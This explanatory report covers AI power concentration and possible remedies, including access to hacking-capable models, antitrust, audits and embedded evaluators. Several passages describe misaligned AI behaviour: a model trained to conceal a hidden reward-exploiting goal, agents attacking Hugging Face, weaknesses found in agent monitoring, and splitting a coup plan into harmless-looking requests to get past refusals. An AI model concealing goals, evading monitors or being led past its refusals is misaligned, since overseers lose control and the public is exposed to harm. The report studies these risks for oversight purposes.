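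Rivals, courts and voters will also resist, because nearly everyone stands to lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful now. But the record so far is mixed. Twelve states sued over the Paramount merger and got conditions, but the merger went ahead. MPs opposed Palantir's NHS contract and got an end date two years later than they wanted. Anthropic overturned one of the Pentagon's two designations and lost on the other. The critics in these cases won concessions but usually not the result they asked for, though they could fight openly without fear of arrest.

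A misaligned AI, one that does not reliably pursue the goals its users intend, might also be a poor tool for a coup. Plotters who replaced their human allies with it would have nobody left to stop it from turning on them. This should deter careful people, but a reckless leader might try anyway and lose control to the AI. The deterrent also disappears as alignment improves, because an AI that reliably follows orders will follow a plotter's too, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. Progress on making AI obedient therefore increases the need for safeguards on whom it obeys.

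Concentrated power alone is not a permanent catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* implies that anyone forecasting such a catastrophe has to show that people would hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence over them and then lose every realistic way of regaining it. The NHS, for example, depends on Palantir but can still choose another supplier.

This argument puts the burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe. That is the right standard for judging forecasts but a worse one for deciding when to act, because by the time there was good evidence that people had lost every way of recovering their influence, it would be too late to act on it.

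### How 272 experts rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

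Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5, between "substantial" and "severe". It ranked fourth of 24 risks, but only 0.02 points behind the three tied for first: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, with a 95% range of 12.1% to 24.8%. They lowered that estimate to 11% if practical, cost-effective countermeasures were taken. They expected the same countermeasures to reduce the risk from competition between developers by more, from 16.6% to 7%.

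The 18% covers more than the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic. That threshold is less than Paramount paid for Warner Bros. Discovery, including debt. "Authoritarian lock-in" is in the same top level of harm, although it would be far worse. Some of the experts also volunteered for the study, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

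The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because these biases probably affected most of the 24 risks in a similar way. The finding that countermeasures would help less with power than with competition is also more informative than the percentages. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

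## Would spreading control of AI more widely help, and how could it be done?

Spreading control of AI would probably help where AI mainly lets people compete or defend themselves, but it could be disastrous where AI lets one person do enormous harm. The best test so far is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to chosen organisations. Most of the legal remedies governments have for concentration apply to AI products and data, but concentration is greatest in chips and the machines that make them.

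### The case for and against wider access

If rivals, courts and the public have AI about as good as the first mover's, the first mover has less power over them. But the same AI could help criminals break into computer systems or terrorists make biological weapons.

80,000 Hours describes three ways in which concentrating power could reduce danger. A developer without competitors would feel less pressure to skimp on safety. A single dominant country would have no equally powerful rival to fight. If only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, far fewer people could misuse them.

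The number of users matters because one attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each user has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing one with a model. The chance that at least one of n users does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^n, which is 0.1% for 10,000 users and 63% for 10 million. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the help that a widely available model gives to defenders and the chance that its owner abuses it.

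80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become the only leader could be more dangerous than the competition it would end. If the winner might dominate everyone else, each competitor has more reason to take risks and attack the others. This is a good argument against deliberately creating a single leader, but a weaker one against withholding one dangerous capability for a few months, because that wouldn't necessarily decide who wins.

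The case for wider access also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can fix a flaw and update a billion devices within days, but even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took eight months to get through trials. Wide access is therefore easier to justify for AI that is good at hacking than for AI that is good at biology. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing it with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

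### Who got Claude Mythos, and why

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company kept the model from the public because it lacked safeguards to block dangerous uses. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The aim was to give them time to fix flaws in their software before attackers got a comparable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

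In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access with fewer restrictions.

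### What the chosen defenders achieved

Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Experts checked 1,752 apparently serious flaws that Mythos had found in open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

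Fixing the flaws proved much harder than finding them. By late May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In November, the security company VulnCheck called the findings underwhelming in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public figures showed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

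The 217 fixes understate the benefit. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the published figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the public list shows. VulnCheck notes that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were unimportant, but a successful defence would produce the same result.

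The programme probably helped large companies more than it helped volunteers, because companies can pay people to check reports and write fixes. Giving everyone the same model would not remove that advantage.

### How selective access became an advantage

American banks got Mythos first. *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026) reports that the head of Germany's central bank called for all institutions to have it, partly to keep competition fair. Mythos was useful for more than fixing software, and helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

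*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by mid-May the European Commission had been asking for access for weeks without success. The White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic might also want to limit leaks and work only with the best testers. These are legitimate reasons, but they left a private company and one government deciding which other countries could use the model to test their defences.

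The OECD thinks selective access can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. Glasswing's launch partners included companies from all four industries. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so the advantage Anthropic wanted to give them over attackers was also an advantage over their competitors.

This advantage was fairly short-lived. OpenAI offered European authorities its own cybersecurity model in May, and the public got Fable 5 nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. But access that depends on one supplier can disappear. In June the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

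Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria for access and hear appeals from organisations it rejected, which would make access fairer without giving the model to everyone.

### Open-weight models spread control irreversibly

Nobody can suspend access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models also help new companies compete. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

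The drawback of open-weight models is that users can remove their safeguards, including those against biological misuse, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025.

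At that pace, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. It may take longer, because Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested it. But Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Selective access therefore gives defenders only months to prepare.

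Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Open-weight models can therefore weaken American first movers while strengthening Chinese ones. However, a company that has downloaded Qwen depends on Alibaba only for new versions.

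Two Republican chairs of US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating this trend in April with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). According to their November report, as cited in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), 60% of American use of the routing service OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

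The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks and notes that DoorDash already treats the models' outputs as untrusted. He thinks the greater danger is that American developers will lose to cheaper competitors.

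Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairs also propose an American open-weight initiative with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This would do more to spread control than a ban, because it would add suppliers. But the chairs also want to stop Chinese developers from using distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. Distillation helps followers catch up, so preventing it would protect the leaders.

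Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open-weight models, which would change the risks American developers face. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks of these models, but only at chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, and in November the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely through data centres abroad.

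### Merger control and antitrust

An open-weight model helped Anysphere compete as a newcomer. In August, SpaceX, which has its own frontier models, bought the company in a deal that valued it at $60 billion. Merger control is meant to stop such purchases when they would substantially reduce competition.

Antitrust action has worked at least once in the chip industry. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

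Companies can partly avoid merger control by licensing a rival's technology and hiring its staff instead of buying the company. Britain's competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024. The following March, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger powers. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that makes rival AI chips, and hired its leaders, reportedly for about $20 billion. Merger control also cannot undo a monopoly that a company built without buying its competitors, as ASML largely did.

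Governments can use antitrust law against a company that abuses an existing monopoly, but the process is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for its Gemini assistant, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026.

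In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, counted the antitrust cases against Google and Meta as major legal wins. But Meta won its case that November because the judge found that it did not currently have a monopoly. Competition from TikTok had grown while the case was in progress. A slow case can fail because the market has changed, or succeed too late to help the rivals it was meant to protect.

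### The EU's rules for large platforms

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid this delay by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. For example, gatekeepers may not rank their own products above competitors' without justification, and they must let users take their data elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

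The law covers search engines, operating systems, cloud services and virtual assistants, but does not list AI models as a separate category. The European Commission can therefore regulate Google's AI through Android and search more easily than it can regulate a company that sells only a model. In January 2026, the Commission began proceedings, with a six-month deadline, to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors. In November 2025, it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should also count as gatekeepers, which could extend the law to a more concentrated stage of AI supply.

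Portability, the ability to move data between suppliers, matters more when no supplier stays ahead for long. Suppose a rival assistant is worth €50 a year more to a user, but switching costs €120 in time and trouble. The user would need 2.4 years to recover that cost, and by then the leading model would have changed several times. If easy data transfer cut the cost to €20, switching would pay off in about five months.

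European privacy law already gives people a right to move data they have provided, but not everything a company has inferred from it. The EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch since September 2025, and bans switching fees from January 2027. Hospitals stay with their suppliers in large part because their staff know the systems, and neither law changes that. Interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, could help hospitals more, because they could replace one part of a system at a time.

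### AI answers and collective bargaining

The main European case on AI answers uses ordinary competition law. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or letting them opt out while still appearing in search. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews.

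An individual right to refuse gives a publisher little bargaining power, because Google can usually get similar information elsewhere. Publishers could demand more by bargaining as a group. Suppose ten publishers cover much the same events, and losing one would cost an AI company $1 million, but losing all ten would cost it $40 million. If they negotiate separately, each can demand at most $1 million, or $10 million in total. Together they could demand up to $40 million.

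Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, extend this idea to researchers, artists and other producers of information. Information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. AI makes information even easier to copy and use, and most of the gain goes to whoever has the money to exploit it. They therefore argue that simply making information or models open may help the richest companies most. They want trusted organisations to hold people's information and negotiate who may use it, for what purposes and at what price.

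The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, because American authorities may treat competitors who negotiate a joint price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to create a safe harbour for such groups. Australia and Canada already let news publishers bargain collectively with large platforms. But a buyer can still refuse to deal, as Meta did in 2023 when it responded to Canada's law by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there.

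If publishers bargained as a group, an AI company could still use synthetic data, material it had already copied, or work from publishers that refused to join. Collective bargaining would therefore work best for new information that the company cannot get elsewhere, such as today's reporting. It would give publishers income and some control over how AI companies use their work, but would do little to change who owns the chips.

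### Public compute

Governments can also buy computing power and lend it to universities and small companies. The United States has run a pilot programme since 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer became fully operational in 2025.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. Together they provide about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Researchers can use a machine of this size to test models or train specialised ones, but not to compete with the largest developers. Matching those developers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a government would probably buy most of the chips from Nvidia.

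Public compute spreads control of data centres without reducing concentration in chips. It also gives the government more power, since officials decide who can use the machines. 80,000 Hours warns that measures against one powerful actor can strengthen another, and suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that no single government controls most of them.

### Sharing medicines and health records

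In medicine, governments can override a drug patent by issuing a compulsory licence, a remedy that the other fields lack. Under the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, a government must usually try to negotiate with the patent owner first, though not in an emergency, and must ensure that the owner gets adequate payment.

In 2012 India licensed a local company, Natco, to make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. The price of a month's treatment fell by about 97%, from 280,000 rupees to 8,800. Poor countries without drug factories can import medicines made under a special form of the licence, but the procedure is so cumbersome that only one such deal has gone through, for HIV drugs that Canada shipped to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009.

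A compulsory licence would work for an AI-designed pill that other companies can make. It wouldn't force a company to explain a difficult manufacturing process or give others access to a secret drug-design model such as IsoDDE. A government could use it to make a treatment more widely available, but the first mover would keep its advantage in finding new drugs.

The European Health Data Space, an EU law that took effect in March 2025, acts earlier by opening up the health records that developers need. Hospitals and other data holders will have to make records available to researchers and companies that get a permit from a public body. Permit holders can train AI on the records inside a secure system but cannot take personal data out of it. The law forbids some uses, such as setting insurance premiums, and lets patients opt out.

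This could weaken the advantage of a record-system supplier like Epic, because a European start-up could train on records from many hospitals without installing its own software in them. But most of the data-sharing rules do not apply until March 2029, and those for genetic data start in 2031. Large AI companies can also apply for permits, and they have more chips to make use of what they find, so the law may spread access to data while adding to the advantage of the companies with the most compute.

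### Sharing the profits

A windfall clause would share the profits from AI but not control of it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies should promise, before they become extremely rich, to give away part of any profits that are large relative to the world economy.

For example, a company might promise to give away 1% of the part of its profits that falls between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and the company earned $2 trillion, it would pay 1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion. If it earned $500 billion, it would pay only $4 billion, so the promise costs little unless the company becomes far more profitable than any today.

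No frontier developer is known to have signed a windfall clause, and OpenAI's history suggests that one would need strong enforcement. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company instead. A windfall clause could prevent poverty even if AI replaced most workers, but people who live on a company's payments have less power over it than workers it needs.

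### Remedies that act on chips, and in time

Of these remedies, only merger control and antitrust act directly on chipmaking, where concentration is greatest. Neither can quickly create a competitor to ASML, but authorities could still stop Nvidia from buying rivals or punishing customers who use other chips. The OECD wants competition authorities to work with energy and digital regulators so that a bottleneck in chips or electricity does not harm competition further along the supply chain.

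It also recommends making data, compute and skills easier to obtain, making AI systems work together, and examining partnerships as well as acquisitions. It warns that acting early may hold back innovation, while acting late may let concentration become entrenched. If leads among AI models keep eroding within months, waiting does little harm. It does much more harm at the chip stage, where leads have lasted for years, or if AI research speeds up.

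Antitrust lawsuits, new public data centres and the European Health Data Space could come too late to restrain a company that was quickly extending its lead. The Google search case took almost five years from lawsuit to remedy. METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before. If that pace held, a case of the same length would span more than nine years of progress at the earlier rate. Rules already in force, such as merger notification and the Digital Markets Act, have a better chance of working if officials can apply them within months.

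The fastest remedy would be to give several independent bodies access to the leading developer's strongest model, including versions it uses only internally. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos without building a new data centre or waiting for a court. But the developer would still own the model and the chips, and could withdraw access just when its lead became dangerous, so outsiders would need a legal right to it.

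## What rules could limit the use of AI power?

Governments and companies could also leave the leading AI developers in place and restrict what they do with their systems. Most current restrictions are voluntary promises that developers can withdraw. The US government can act much more forcefully. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, but it has published no rules for using that power.

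A restriction works only if somebody can notice a breach and the people it restricts cannot simply remove it.

| Measure | Whom it binds | How a breach would come to light | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules for a model's behaviour | The developer | Outsiders test the model | The developer |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | The developer | Auditors examine the model and its training data | The developer, unless a law requires audits |
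| Whistleblower protection | Employers | Staff report it | The legislature |
| Outside assessors | The developer that invites them | Assessors publish reports | The developer |
| Military AI that refuses unlawful orders | Armed forces and their suppliers | Investigators test systems and read logs | The defence minister, unless a law requires refusals |
| Divided command over automated forces | Political and military leaders | Other commanders or legislators object | The head of government, unless a law divides command |
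| International rules on autonomous weapons | States that accept them | Other states gather evidence, with difficulty | Any state, by withdrawing |
| Disclosure of a chatbot's instructions | The developer | Researchers compare instructions with answers | The developer, or the legislature if a law requires disclosure |
| Rights to an explanation, a review and a change of provider | Mostly the organisation using the AI | People complain or sue | The legislature |
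| US government vetting of new models | Developers | Outsiders can hardly tell while the rules are secret | The president or Congress |

### Models that refuse to help with a coup

Anthropic trains Claude on a published set of principles it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. It tells Claude to consider how someone is gaining power, whether courts, voters or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models to undermine people's autonomy or participation in civic life.

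These rules are meant to give AI workers something like the ability that human soldiers and officials have to refuse orders. Anyone can check whether a public model will help plan a coup when asked directly, but a real plotter could split the plan into requests that don't look like a coup by themselves. He could ask one copy of the model to plan troop rotations, another to draft an emergency decree and a third to list the staff of a television station. 80,000 Hours recommends red-teaming the rules, which means having people search for ways to get a model to help with a power grab despite them.

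Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The models that matter most for a seizure of power are probably those that an army or the developer uses, and the public cannot test them.

### How to find a hidden loyalty

A developer could publish good rules and still secretly train its model to serve the chief executive. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could uncover this kind of hidden goal. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed.

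The experiment tested only one planted goal, and a company that wanted to hide a loyalty could remove the evidence from the training data before an audit. Still, the experiment suggests that outsiders need much more access than customers get. 80,000 Hours also recommends better information security inside laboratories, to make it harder for anyone to tamper with a model during development.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

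Two developers have begun to give outsiders this kind of access. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after details emerged of an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar commitment.

Anthropic acted first. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when the issue is important enough.

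OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.

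Apollo's published terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are tighter than METR's terms at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more details of what OpenAI may withhold.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert controls |
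| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the forbidden categories | OpenAI approves the staff, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Can the company suppress a finding because it is unfavourable? | No | No |
| Can the assessor comment on redactions? | Yes | Yes, including on how they affect its conclusions |

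Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. These messages could reveal problems the assessors did not think to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

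Outsiders have already found problems on less generous terms. METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a review published five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

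METR's team has less power and independence than the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares it. Those examiners are officials with legal powers whom regulators place inside large banks, and the banks cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, and no law requires either company to keep them. Reuters reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

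These assessments are also designed mainly to catch disobedient AI. Apollo asks whether a model might work against its developer's intentions, but a model that secretly served the developer's chief executive might be doing what the developer intended. METR has a better chance of noticing this kind of abuse at Anthropic because it can report on the company's practices as well as its models.

### Protecting staff who speak out

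An employee may be the only person who knows that an executive has asked for a hidden loyalty to be built into an AI system. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and threatened to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

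An engineer whose manager asks her to make a model favour the company's political allies might get no protection from SB 53 if she reported the request, because nobody would necessarily die and she might not count as safety staff. Other laws protect employees who report crimes, but secretly biasing a model may not be a crime. Legislators could close this gap by making it illegal to build hidden loyalties into a model and protecting anyone who reports one.

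### Orders that military AI should refuse

American soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should have a similar duty to refuse illegal actions. They warn of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for whoever controls them.

Nearly all military orders are lawful, so even an AI system that identifies illegal orders very accurately would refuse more lawful orders than illegal ones. Suppose an army gives its AI systems 100,000 orders, of which ten are clearly illegal. A system that catches 90% of the illegal orders and refuses 0.1% of the lawful ones would refuse nine illegal orders and about 100 lawful ones. In a battle, refusing a lawful order could get the army's own soldiers killed.

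A short list of forbidden acts, such as firing on peaceful protesters or arresting legislators, would cause fewer mistakes than a general instruction to obey the law. Someone would also have to review refusals quickly, and it should not be the person who gave the order.

AI suppliers in the United States now run a legal risk if they choose to build refusals into their models, because the D.C. Circuit treated trained refusals as a form of manipulation when it ruled against Anthropic. Congress could remove that risk by writing the required refusals into law. This would also stop a defence secretary from deleting them and answer the complaint that unelected companies are making military policy.

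### Dividing command over automated forces

Another proposal is to divide command so that no single person controls enough automated weapons to take over the country. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of winning over any one commander. If one commander controls all the automated forces, the plot succeeds 10% of the time. If five commanders each control a fifth and the plot needs three of them, it succeeds about 0.9% of the time, provided they decide independently.

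This protection would largely disappear if all five forces ran on the same company's model, because a single hidden loyalty or successful hack could let someone take control of them all. To keep it, an army would need several suppliers as well as several commanders, which costs more and makes the forces harder to coordinate in a war. The United States is moving towards central control in at least one respect, since Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put one officer in charge of supplying drones and robots to all the armed forces.

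### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

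The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so either country could block a binding text. Breaches would also be hard to prove. Depending on its software, the same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack by itself, and investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage which it did.

Rules under this convention would do little to prevent a coup or a violent crackdown. The convention covers armed conflict, including civil war, but not riots and similar disturbances. A government that used armed robots against protesters might therefore break its own laws or human rights law without violating the new rules.

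### Disclosing how AI systems handle information

Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions costs a developer almost nothing. After xAI published Grok's, the *New York Times* could measure how successive versions had changed its political answers. A legal duty to publish the instructions, with a dated record of every change, would let outsiders repeat this test on other chatbots. Published instructions would not reveal a slant that came from training. 80,000 Hours wants governments to require broader disclosure, including models' capabilities, safeguards and risk assessments, and how people are using them.

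Media-plurality laws try to stop a few owners from controlling the news. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires EU countries to assess how media mergers could affect editorial independence and the diversity of news. But Google can change which newsrooms people find without buying any. Regulators could instead require large AI services to report what share of their news citations goes to each media owner and to explain large changes. Letting a regulator order a different mix would be riskier, because a government could use that power to promote friendly outlets.

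### An explanation, a review and a way out

A small company that loses access to a cloud service, or a patient whose treatment depends on an AI system, may need a remedy even if the owner's politics are irrelevant. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that market power becomes "private governance" when a company's contracts and technical choices set conditions that other people cannot negotiate. He thinks the danger to human rights is greatest when four conditions coincide:

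- The service is important to economic or social life.
- The provider is hard to replace.
- Its decisions are opaque.
- Nobody can get an effective review of them.

This test is more useful than market share because it shows what to fix. ChatGPT gets most web visits to chatbots, but users can switch in minutes. Palantir's NHS platform is much harder to replace, though Parliament can question ministers about it and parts of the contract are public. Reviews are most important where switching is slow, while users most need exit rights when a provider cannot or will not explain itself.

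EU law provides only some of these remedies. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but people generally cannot rely on it directly to challenge a company's business decisions. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, but it does not require an assessment of every cloud contract or partnership between AI companies.

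Marciniak wants these assessments wherever AI affects access to jobs, education, healthcare, public benefits, essential services or information. He also wants everyone materially affected by an AI-supported decision to be able to identify the person who made it, understand the reasons, see the relevant evidence and appeal. The institution using the AI would remain responsible, so a hospital could not send a patient to its software supplier for an answer.

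Marciniak recommends that public bodies' contracts require portable data and records, documented connections to other software, independent audits and a credible exit plan. An exit plan might have helped the NHS leave Palantir in 2027. His paper reviews existing research and law, so it does not measure how well these remedies would work.

Rights of appeal also do little against small harms spread over many people. If a chatbot moves millions of users' opinions by one point each, no user has a decision to appeal. Regulators or researchers would have to look for the pattern across all users.

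### The US system for vetting new models

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
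3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government helps the developer choose those partners.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

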